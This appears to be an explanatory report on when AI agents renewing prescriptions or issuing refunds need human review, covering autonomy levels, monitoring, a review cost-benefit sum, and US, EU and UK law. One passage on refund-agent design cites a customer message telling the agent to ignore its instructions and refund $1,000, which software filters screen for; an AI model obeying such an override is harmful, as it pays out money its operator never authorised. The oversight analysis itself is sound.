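# Human review and autonomy for AI agents in healthcare and customer service

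## What an AI agent may do and how people can oversee it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that can act through tools, such as by sending a prescription to a pharmacy or refunding a customer's card. Clinics and companies now use agents to renew prescriptions, answer patients, issue refunds and change customer accounts. Some of these are consequential actions, which can harm a person's health, finances or rights if they are wrong. Regulators and firms therefore have to decide which actions an agent may complete alone and which a person must check. Many start by limiting the agent to recommendations and let it act later, if at all.

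### Recommending and acting

The word "agent" has no settled meaning, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) complain in *Defining AI Agents*, and even the leading AI companies stress different things. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and excludes simple chatbots because their models do not control a workflow. Anthropic emphasizes a model that directs its own process and use of tools. The definition above is closer to the one that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distilled from earlier work: software that includes at least one AI model and operates and takes actions in some environment.

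For oversight, the useful distinction is between an action and a recommendation, which has no effect until a person acts on it. Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* gives the example of one system that lists good restaurants and free evenings, and another that books the table and sends the invitations. If the first system makes a mistake, the customer gets a bad list, but a mistake by the second creates a real booking for the wrong night, and a restaurant that gets enough of these bookings loses money.

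The two systems may use the same model, but they differ in whether the software has a tool that completes the step and whether it may use that tool without a person's approval.

### A renewal and a refund from start to finish

Utah already has a programme in which an AI agent renews prescriptions. In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, has ten tablets left and requests a renewal through his clinic's app. The agent checks his record for the dose, the date of his last visit, his recent blood tests and his other drugs. It asks him about new symptoms and medicines, compares his answers with the clinic's renewal rules, and finds no reason to withhold another 90-day supply.

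So far nothing has changed outside the software. A system that only recommends stops here and puts a draft in a doctor's queue, and if the doctor never opens it, the man gets no pills. An agent that can act makes one more tool call to send the prescription, then a pharmacist fills it and the man takes the pills.

Suppose the patient forgot to mention that another doctor has started him on spironolactone, which can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels when taken with lisinopril. The draft and the transmitted prescription contain the same mistake, but a doctor who reads the draft may catch it before it is sent. After that, the pharmacist may catch it. If the pharmacist doesn't, perhaps nobody will until a blood test some weeks later, or until his heartbeat becomes irregular.

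Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. In the kind of design that OpenAI's guide sketches, software filters first check the message for attempts at manipulation (the guide's example is a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000). One agent then sorts the request and passes it to a second, which has tools for tracking orders and starting refunds. The second agent finds the order, confirms the delivery and checks the complaint against the refund policy. If the system can only recommend, it then shows a support worker the proposed $40 refund, with a reason and a button to approve it. If the agent can act, it issues the refund itself using the refund tool.

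If an agent refunds $40 that the customer already got back by telephone last week, the company loses $40 and may find out when it next reconciles its books. Wrongly refusing a refund or declining a renewal also has consequences, but these mistakes are easier to overlook because nothing odd appears in the payment records, and the company learns of them only if the customer complains.

### Where a person can step in

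Under prior review, a person checks each proposed action before it takes effect. The reviewer checks a prescription renewal after it is drafted and before it is sent, and a refund after the amount is proposed and before the payment tool is called. Only this kind of review can stop every kind of harm, including irreversible harm, but it also takes the most reviewer time. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action. They also note that an approval prompt does little good when the person answering it cannot tell what the agent has done. A doctor who sees only "renew lisinopril, 90 days?" has this problem, but could check the request if the prompt also showed the drug list, the date of the last potassium test and the patient's own answers.

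Retrospective review happens after an action has taken effect and covers either all actions or a sample. A support manager might read fifty of yesterday's refunds, and a physician might go through last week's renewals and telephone the man on spironolactone. The call helps much more if he has taken three tablets than if he is already in hospital, so this kind of review is more useful the sooner it follows the action.

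Live monitoring means watching the agent while it works, with the power to stop it. A person can't usefully watch a single refund that takes four seconds, but can watch the agent's overall activity for signs such as the number of refunds per hour, a jump in the average amount, a sudden run of renewals for one drug, or the opening of records for patients who made no request. Software does most of the watching and alerts a person. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar argues that live monitoring is needed because limits set in advance help only against failures that somebody predicted. According to Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agents, and a badly tuned system either sends operators too many alerts or misses the failures that matter.

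In an escalation, the agent or a rule around it hands a case to a person. OpenAI recommends escalating after repeated failures, such as several unsuccessful attempts to work out what the customer wants, and for high-risk actions, such as large refunds. For high-risk actions, it advises human oversight only "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Fixed rules can handle some cases, for example by sending a person any refund above $200 and any renewal for a patient whose blood test is overdue. The rest depend on the agent recognising that a case is unusual, for example because the customer mentions in passing that the kettle burned her hand. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, since an agent instructed to ask before consequential actions may still fail to recognise them, and a case it misses looks like any other completed case.

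Some controls don't require a person to be involved when the agent acts. Passi and Singh use "steering" to mean shaping the task, constraints and permissions before the agent starts. Examples include a refund tool that cannot pay out more than $100 and a prescription renewal agent with no access to opioids.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines since long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which is about remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a much-cited ten-level scale. At the lowest level, the human does everything. Around the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and one level higher it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it in time. At the highest level, the computer acts and ignores the human.

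A single scale hides the fact that a task has parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four of them: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level for each. The recommending version of the renewal system has heavy automation in the first two, some in the third and none in the fourth. Parasuraman and his co-authors also warned that automation changes human work instead of merely replacing it. A doctor who used to write renewals and now approves drafts has a different job, and may be worse at it. (The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias, and the experiments on it come later.)

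For AI agents, Feng and colleagues define five levels by what the user does:

| Level | The user's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck or before consequential actions |
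| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The scheme needs one adjustment here because its "user" is whoever made the request. In the refund case, that is the customer, who is unlikely to reject a refund that is too generous. The person who approves the payment works for the company and has different information and interests.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey that deals mainly with medical imaging, describes a shorter scheme for medicine, with three levels. Assisted agents make suggestions, and a clinician confirms every decision. Cooperative agents break up a task and use tools by themselves, but a clinician reviews the result before any clinical action. Fully autonomous agents run a workflow from end to end and escalate exceptions. Zhu, Tian and colleagues write that no current system fully reaches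 this third level, which covers a whole chain from checking the quality of a scan through diagnosis to booking the follow-up. An agent far below that level can still take a consequential action alone, such as renewing one patient's lisinopril without a doctor.

That is a good reason to attach a level to an action and not to a product. One customer-service agent might look up orders with no review, pay refunds under $50 alone, ask before paying larger ones, and do no more than recommend that the company close an account. To call the whole thing "level 4" would tell a regulator almost nothing about the account closures. In IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, one arrangement works in just this way, with human approval only for critical steps such as deleting a database or making a payment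 above a set amount. (The authority updated the January text on 20 May 2026, adding case studies and new practices, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports.)

The level of autonomy for an action is also a choice. Feng and colleagues stress that a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step, while a weaker one can safely run alone on a narrow, simple task. Their main practical proposal, however, sets one maximum level for the whole agent. Outside bodies would certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its tools and environment. If an agent has one harmless tool and one dangerous one, a single limit will be too low for the first or too high for the second. Their renewal rule is sounder because adding a new tool would invalidate the old certificate.

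### Sorting the actions

If each action gets its own level, someone has to sort the actions. IMDA defines risk in the usual way, as likelihood combined with impact, and lists factors that raise each: access to sensitive data, the ability to change records as well as read them, a complicated task, and exposure to untrusted material from the web. OpenAI proposes rating every tool as low, medium or high risk on similar grounds. For prescriptions and refunds, the sorting depends mostly on four features.

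Severity is the obvious one, and the gap between a wrong refund and a wrong drug is wide enough that nobody disputes it.

Reversibility is harder to judge. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments, and its examples of high-stakes actions include final decisions in healthcare, so a literal reader would send both the $40 kettle payment and the lisinopril prescription to a person. Yet the same document describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. That threshold makes sense because a company can write off $40, which is nearly as good as getting it back. A clinic can cancel a prescription until the patient collects it, and can still warn him afterwards, but it cannot take back a tablet he has swallowed.

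An agent's mistake can therefore be reversed only for a limited time, so it matters whether anyone notices it before then. Kaffes points out in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that hours or days may pass before anyone does. A refund to the wrong card comes to light when the customer who was owed the money complains, but a patient with high potassium may have no symptoms until serious ones appear.

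The fourth factor is volume. Reviewing ten thousand refunds a month individually is expensive, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. But high volume also lets errors multiply. Unlike a careless support worker, whose mistakes are scattered, an agent that misreads one line of policy can repeat the error in every case where that line applies, making several hundred wrong payments within a week.

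### When a review pays for itself

A simple sum brings most of this together. Let *p* be the agent's error rate, *d* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, *h* the average harm of an uncaught error, and *c* the cost of reviewing one action. Out of every action under review, a fraction *p* is wrong, the reviewer stops a fraction *d* of those, and each one stopped saves *h*. Prior review pays when

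*p* × *d* × *h* > *c*

The cost *c* has to include more than the reviewer's wages. Delay belongs in it, and so do the correct actions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. With invented figures for the two examples:

| | *p* | *d* | *h* | Harm prevented per action | *c* | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 2% | 60% | $40 | $0.48 | $3 | No |
| Renewal | 1% | 60% | $20,000 | $120 | $15 | Yes |

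Over 10,000 refunds, the reviewer would stop 120 of 200 wrong payments, which would save $4,800 but cost $30,000. Over 10,000 renewals, the reviewer would stop 60 of 100 errors, which would save $1.2 million and cost $150,000.

The break-even points are more informative than the verdicts. With the refund agent's error rate and the same reviewer, review becomes worthwhile once the average loss reaches $250, which is one way to set a payment threshold. For the renewal, review stays worthwhile unless the agent errs less than once in 800 cases or the reviewer catches fewer than 7.5% of errors. This apparently wide margin depends on the $20,000 average, which could represent 49 harmless mistakes and one that costs a million dollars. A clinic could run the agent for months, see only harmless mistakes, and wrongly conclude that *h* is close to zero.

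Wrongly overturned actions can also cancel the savings from review. Suppose that the $15 covers only the doctor's time and the delay, and that each correct renewal the doctor blocks costs $1,000 in missed doses and repeat appointments. If the doctor blocks 1% of correct renewals, the cost of review rises to about $25, and review is still clearly worthwhile. At 12%, it rises to about $134, and the clinic would do better without the doctor's review. That rate is probably far too high for lisinopril, but it is a real possibility in harder tasks. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that people can make a result worse when the material is too complex for them to follow.

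The sum fits prior review best. For retrospective review, *h* must include only the harm that can still be undone. But a retrospective reviewer who finds that the agent has misread a policy line can have the mistake corrected and prevent the next several hundred errors, a benefit the case-by-case sum omits. A company also needs *p* to decide whether to review, yet it learns *p* largely by reviewing. If it stops reviewing, it will keep using its last estimate.

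Much of the disagreement over autonomy is about the values of these terms. People who want a person to approve every consequential action tend to think the averages understate *h*. Supporters of staged autonomy want agents to start with recommendations or prior review, with less review as evidence accumulates. They treat *p* as unknown at first and expect to recalculate along the way. Those who would let agents act alone now on bounded tasks emphasize *c*, including the wait for patients, and doubt that tired reviewers come close to 60%.

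The other dispute is whether such a sum should settle the matter. The clinic pays *c* and the patient suffers most of *h*, so a clinic that counts only its own money will stop reviewing too early. Someone who believes that patients have a right to a human decision about their treatment will hold that view whether the sum comes to $14 or $16.

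## Which healthcare actions the law reserves for people

The law already requires a person for some healthcare actions, but nobody has compiled a single list of them. In the United States, federal device law covers the software, state licensing law covers prescribing, and a few recent state laws cover particular acts, such as refusing to pay for treatment. An agent that renews lisinopril prescriptions falls under both device law and licensing law.

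### Software that advises a clinician

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Makers of many devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them. In 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. To be exempt, the software has to meet four criteria:

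1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
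4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria are about inputs. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), classifies a single potassium result in a patient's record as medical information and the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software can therefore qualify if it works from a radiologist's written report, but not if it reads the scan itself. The lisinopril agent meets both criteria because it works from records, test results and the patient's answers.

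The third criterion covers only software that makes recommendations to health professionals. The FDA also excludes software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", or whose maker intends it to replace the professional's judgment. Software that gives a doctor a ranked list of blood-pressure drugs to choose from meets the criterion, but an agent that sends the prescription itself does not, because no professional receives a recommendation.

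### What the clinician must be able to check

The fourth criterion is the closest that device law comes to a standard for human review. The FDA recommends that the maker supply, in the software or its labelling:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, including whose data it used and what clinical studies found
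- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing, corrupted or unexpected

One of the agency's examples is software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. The maker names the practice guidelines the list is based on, and the output shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria and whether the record lacks any expected data. The decision isn't urgent, and the doctor has the training to understand the guidelines.

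The bare renewal prompt described earlier would fail this test. Even with the fuller version, the doctor could miss the spironolactone unless the prompt also warned that the drug list may omit other doctors' prescriptions. For renewals, the most useful part of the FDA's guidance is probably its advice to show what is unknown as well as what is known. It is probably also the easiest part for a designer to neglect, because a summary looks more finished without the unknowns.

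Too much information can also overwhelm a reviewer. The FDA advises makers to present the details most important to the decision first and keep the rest available.

The FDA assumes that a doctor who has to act at once has no real chance to examine the basis of a recommendation, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion. The agency explains this by automation bias, which it divides into following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. Lawyers at the firm Cooley point out in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The complaint about the citation is fair, but whether the concern is right depends on experiments with clinicians, which a later section covers.

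However, the criterion covers only what the maker intends and what the software makes possible, so a product can qualify even if the doctors who use it approve everything it produces without reading it. At a public briefing in March 2026, published as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that the agency had no specific recommendations on which usability tests would show that a product meets the criterion. The agency may request such tests if it has doubts. The law requires conditions in which reviewers could catch a large share of errors (*d* in the earlier sum), but it doesn't require anyone to measure that share.

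Language models make the fourth criterion harder to apply. The same official said that software built on one may qualify if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. But a model can write a persuasive explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. A safer design would quote the relevant guideline next to the patient's data, so that the doctor can check the recommendation without relying on the model's explanation. The current guidance may allow this design. According to The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA previously recommended describing the software's logic or methods, but a summary of its general approach may now be enough.

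### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The four statutory criteria stayed the same, but the FDA changed how it interprets them and how strictly it plans to enforce the device rules.

The biggest change concerns software that recommends one treatment instead of a list. Under the 2022 guidance, such software failed the third criterion. Covington, another law firm, notes that this seemed to require developers to offer a list even when only one option made clinical sense. The FDA still holds that a single recommendation fails the criterion, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without a vote in Congress.

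The agency paired its examples to show where this leniency stops:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still does |
|---|---|
| Predicting future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Recommending an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
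| Directing a patient with chronic back pain to conservative care or a surgeon | Doing so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarising a radiologist's findings, with a suggested diagnosis | Analysing the image to produce those findings |

Every example in the left column assumes that a professional will consider the output.

The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate," so no one can say exactly when an option is the only one that qualifies. For a stable patient with recent blood tests, renewing lisinopril might be the only appropriate option. For the man who has started spironolactone, a doctor might order a potassium test first, lower a dose or stop one of the drugs. An agent without information about the second drug will identify only one sensible option in both cases. A developer who wants to rely on the new policy therefore needs a way to tell these patients apart, or at least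 to show the doctor that the agent can't.

The second change, which concerns urgent use, is smaller than it looks. In 2022 the FDA treated urgent use as a failure of the third criterion. It now considers urgency only under the fourth, which depends on whether the professional has time to review the recommendation. In principle a developer can argue that its users have time, and the FDA said in March that not every prediction about the next 24 hours fails. But Covington concludes that the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed.

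The FDA announced no new policy on software for patients, but its guidance does state that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. It also refers developers to older policies for the cases in which the agency won't enforce the rules, so Covington's description of the FDA as silent is slightly too strong. The lack of a new policy still matters because drafts written before 2022 proposed leniency for some patient tools, and the agency has not revived that proposal. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) points out that the agency also skipped the usual consultation.

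The FDA may develop a broader framework. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including agents, and took comments until 19 October. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the framework would grade risk by how strongly the software directs an action or takes one by itself, and by how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether functions used by patients carry more risk than those used by professionals.

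This would suit agents better than a test built around advice to doctors, but it has no legal force yet. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper, which poses 26 questions, is neither draft nor final guidance. MedTech Dive reported that, as of September, no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Some of the people who would do the reviewing also object to carrying the responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers have lobbied the FDA to hold developers accountable for these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them.

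### Why prescribing is a separate question

FDA clearance would not allow the lisinopril agent to prescribe lawfully in most of the country. Device law governs whether a company may sell a product, but the authority to prescribe comes from a licence. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and leaves the licensing to the states. States license physicians and, with varying limits, other professionals such as nurse practitioners and dentists. Prescribers also need a federal registration for controlled drugs such as opioids.

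A refill and a renewal differ in law, although people often use the words interchangeably. When a doctor writes a prescription with three refills, the pharmacist can supply the drug three more times under the original order. Authorising more after that is a renewal, which is a new prescribing decision. Software has long processed refills without much controversy. Utah's programme is controversial because its agent makes renewal decisions.

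The law already allows some refills without a prescriber's approval. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), most states let a pharmacist supply an emergency or continuing refill of a long-term, non-controlled drug after failing to reach the prescriber. Utah's rule allows 30 days' supply or the quantity last dispensed. The office uses this to argue that renewal decisions based on limited information are not new. It concedes that the comparison "is not a complete defense", because the pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face. The state can also revoke a pharmacist's licence.

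Utah avoided the licensing obstacle by waiving its own rules for Doctronic, the company that runs the renewal agent. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services outright. But a state cannot waive federal law, and it isn't obvious that a company with a waiver is a "practitioner licensed by law". This question hardly matters in the programme's first phase, because a licensed physician reviews and authorises each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but it becomes pressing once that review stops.

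The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would allow an AI system to count as a prescribing practitioner if the state has authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the system. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, described a bill of this kind as still pending after Utah's programme had begun. The Schweikert bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

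Doctronic would meet at most the first of that bill's conditions, although many people would read the bill as permitting what Utah is doing. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, according to a story The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in July.

### The FDA and the Utah programme

The FDA has taken no public action against the programme. An FDA spokesperson said only that the agency was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. The Associated Press described the FDA's approach as hands-off. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. They regard their agent as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

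Penn LDI disagrees, arguing that this use meets the definition of a device under the FDA's own guidance. A *New England Journal of Medicine* article, quoted by the advocacy group Public Citizen, concludes more cautiously that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device". Law360 reports that some legal experts believe the FDA is choosing not to oversee AI chatbots.

The critics have the stronger legal argument. An agent can practise medicine and also be a medical device, so Utah's authority over prescribers does not exempt their tools from federal law. States license surgeons, for example, and the FDA still regulates the robots they operate with. Under the FDA's criteria, the Doctronic agent falls outside the decision-support exemption because it deals directly with patients. Once physicians stop reviewing its decisions, it would also make no recommendation to a professional, which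 is enough on its own to rule out the exemption. The FDA can still decide not to enforce the rules, which for now leaves Utah's agreement with the company as the main check on the programme.

The state's doctors had little say in that agreement. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in a letter dated 20 April that it had learned of the programme only after it went live. Utah's AI office wants to hold Doctronic to some of a doctor's obligations. The office called in its memorandum for removing a clause in the company's terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment.

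### Denials, messages and therapy

Some state legislatures regulate particular acts instead of classifying the software. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

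The restriction applies only to denials. An insurer can still let software approve a knee operation in seconds, since a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial may leave the patient without the operation. Requiring review before a denial is sensible because it protects the person who would be harmed and spares reviewers the easy approvals. The protection depends on the quality of the review, but it may be hard to distinguish a doctor who agrees with every denial the software proposes from one who considers each case and reaches the same conclusion.

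Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025 and effective from mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review a denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, which covers a nurse's as well as an algorithm's. Proving that a director relied solely on the software will still be difficult unless the insurer records how long the review took and what the director looked at.

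California's other law, AB 3030, is much more permissive. It applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

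So an agent in California may explain a patient's potassium result without anyone checking the message first, if the message includes the notice. The exemption for reviewed messages gives clinics a reason to review, because many would rather leave the notice out. But if a busy nurse glances at the draft and clicks "send", the patient gets an AI-written message with no notice and hardly any more protection than an unreviewed message would give. Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 489, has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that imply their advice comes from a licensed professional.

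Illinois went furthest with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. The act forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

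Illinois requires prior review of treatment plans, as California does for denials. It bars software from holding therapy conversations with clients even if a therapist approves every reply before the client sees it, because the software would still be conducting the exchange. The ban prevents an agent from mishandling a suicidal client in a therapy session, but it also removes whatever help a well-supervised agent might give to people who can't find a therapist. It doesn't cover ordinary chatbots that make no claim to provide therapy, which people can consult about the same problems.

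### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act approaches oversight from the other end. It starts with a class of high-risk systems and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
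- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

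Under these rules, a hospital could let a high-risk agent act without prior review of every action if a trained person monitors it and can stop it, and if that is proportionate to the risk. The Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias in the statute itself. Like the American fourth criterion, though, it regulates the conditions for good oversight but does not require anyone to measure the results, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still accept a bad recommendation.

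The Act nevertheless covers software that US law exempts. European device rules generally require an outside assessment of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, even when a doctor makes the final decision. An AI device that needs this assessment is high-risk under the Act. The Act also lists some uses as high-risk directly, including emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for healthcare services.

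The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for hospitals and developers to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The rules for devices may change again before then, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices out of the group to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. That would leave oversight requirements to later rules made under device law.

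Britain has no equivalent of Article 14 or the American exemption. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) usually treats decision-support software as a device if it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data, even if a clinician makes the decision. In 2023 the agency said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model adapted for medical use probably is one. The agency has tested AI devices in its regulatory sandbox, AI Airlock, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules.

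The law on prescribing is clearer. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 list the practitioners who may prescribe, such as doctors, dentists and suitably qualified nurses and pharmacists. All are people, so an agent in Britain can draft a prescription renewal but cannot authorise it.

### The rules by action

The table shows how these rules apply to seven common actions. The European column describes the AI Act's duties from the dates they begin to apply. National laws on prescribing also apply.

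| Action | FDA device rules | Other US law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a note | Usually none for plain record-keeping; a clinician finalises any suggested diagnosis | Illinois: client's consent if AI records or transcribes therapy | No Article 14 duty unless the software is a high-risk device |
| Message a patient | Treatment recommendations to patients make the software a device | California: review, or an AI notice and a human contact; Illinois: no therapeutic conversation by AI | Article 14 oversight if the software is a high-risk device |
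| Triage | Advice on non-urgent cases can be exempt if a clinician can check its basis; urgent or patient-facing triage is a device function | No specific review rule in the state laws above | Article 14 oversight for emergency triage |
| Deny cover | Outside device rules | California: a licensed professional decides; Arizona: a medical director reviews individually | Article 14 oversight when public authorities decide eligibility for care |
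| Renew a prescription | A draft for a clinician may be exempt; renewal without one probably makes the software a device | A licensed prescriber authorises it, apart from pharmacists' limited refills and Utah's waiver | Article 14 oversight if the software is a high-risk device |
| Newly prescribe | As for renewal | A licensed prescriber authorises it; Utah's waiver covers renewals only | As for renewal |
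| Diagnose from an image | Always a device; the FDA's authorisation sets the clinician's role, and a few authorised products need none | State licensing rules govern the clinician who treats the patient | Article 14 oversight in most cases |

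## Which customer-service actions run without review

In ordinary customer service, hardly any law requires a company to review an agent's action before it takes effect. No statute caps the refunds that software may issue without review, and a shop needs no licence to let an agent change delivery addresses. Companies therefore mostly decide for themselves which actions need review. The law mostly restricts automated decisions that seriously affect someone, gives some customers a right to reach a person, and makes the company responsible for the agent's mistakes.

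### Decisions that seriously affect a customer

The main restriction is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

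A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In practice, this means someone reviews the decision afterwards if the customer asks, and a customer who doesn't object may get no review.

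Article 22 sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The effect of refusing to refund a $40 kettle is almost certainly not significant, while the effect of closing someone's bank account or cutting off their electricity probably is. Many customer-service actions fall in between, such as suspending a marketplace account that brings in half of a seller's income.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and told it to erase the entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that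 its customers made the decisions.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 because the lender drew "strongly" on the score. It rejected the argument that the agency only supplied a score and the lender made the decision, which a company could also make about an agent that only recommends. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that received too low a score refused the loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that, if the score didn't count as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. As Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duty to comply therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender.

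Suppose an agent at a payments company proposes closing accounts for suspected fraud, and an employee has to approve each closure. If employees approve 98% of the proposals, the company has the same problem as in the SCHUFA case, because the agent's proposal determines the outcome almost every time, even though the agent has no formal power to close accounts.

The ruling doesn't transfer perfectly to decisions made inside one company, because the gap in legal protection that worried the judges depended partly on SCHUFA and the bank being separate organisations. Within one company, the more direct question is whether the employee's approval is meaningful enough that the decision is no longer based "solely" on automation. Europe's data protection authorities have long held that token approval doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

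Either way, the answer depends on how the review works in practice. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, notes that the SCHUFA score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. A company would cite a high concordance rate (the share of cases in which the reviewer agrees with the agent) to show that the agent is reliable, but a customer's lawyer could cite the same figure to show that the agent is the one deciding. A 98% rate may simply mean that 98% of the proposals were right. To find out, the company needs the kind of review records suggested earlier for insurers. A manager could also insert some wrong proposals on purpose and count how many the reviewers approve.

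### Reform in Britain and in the EU

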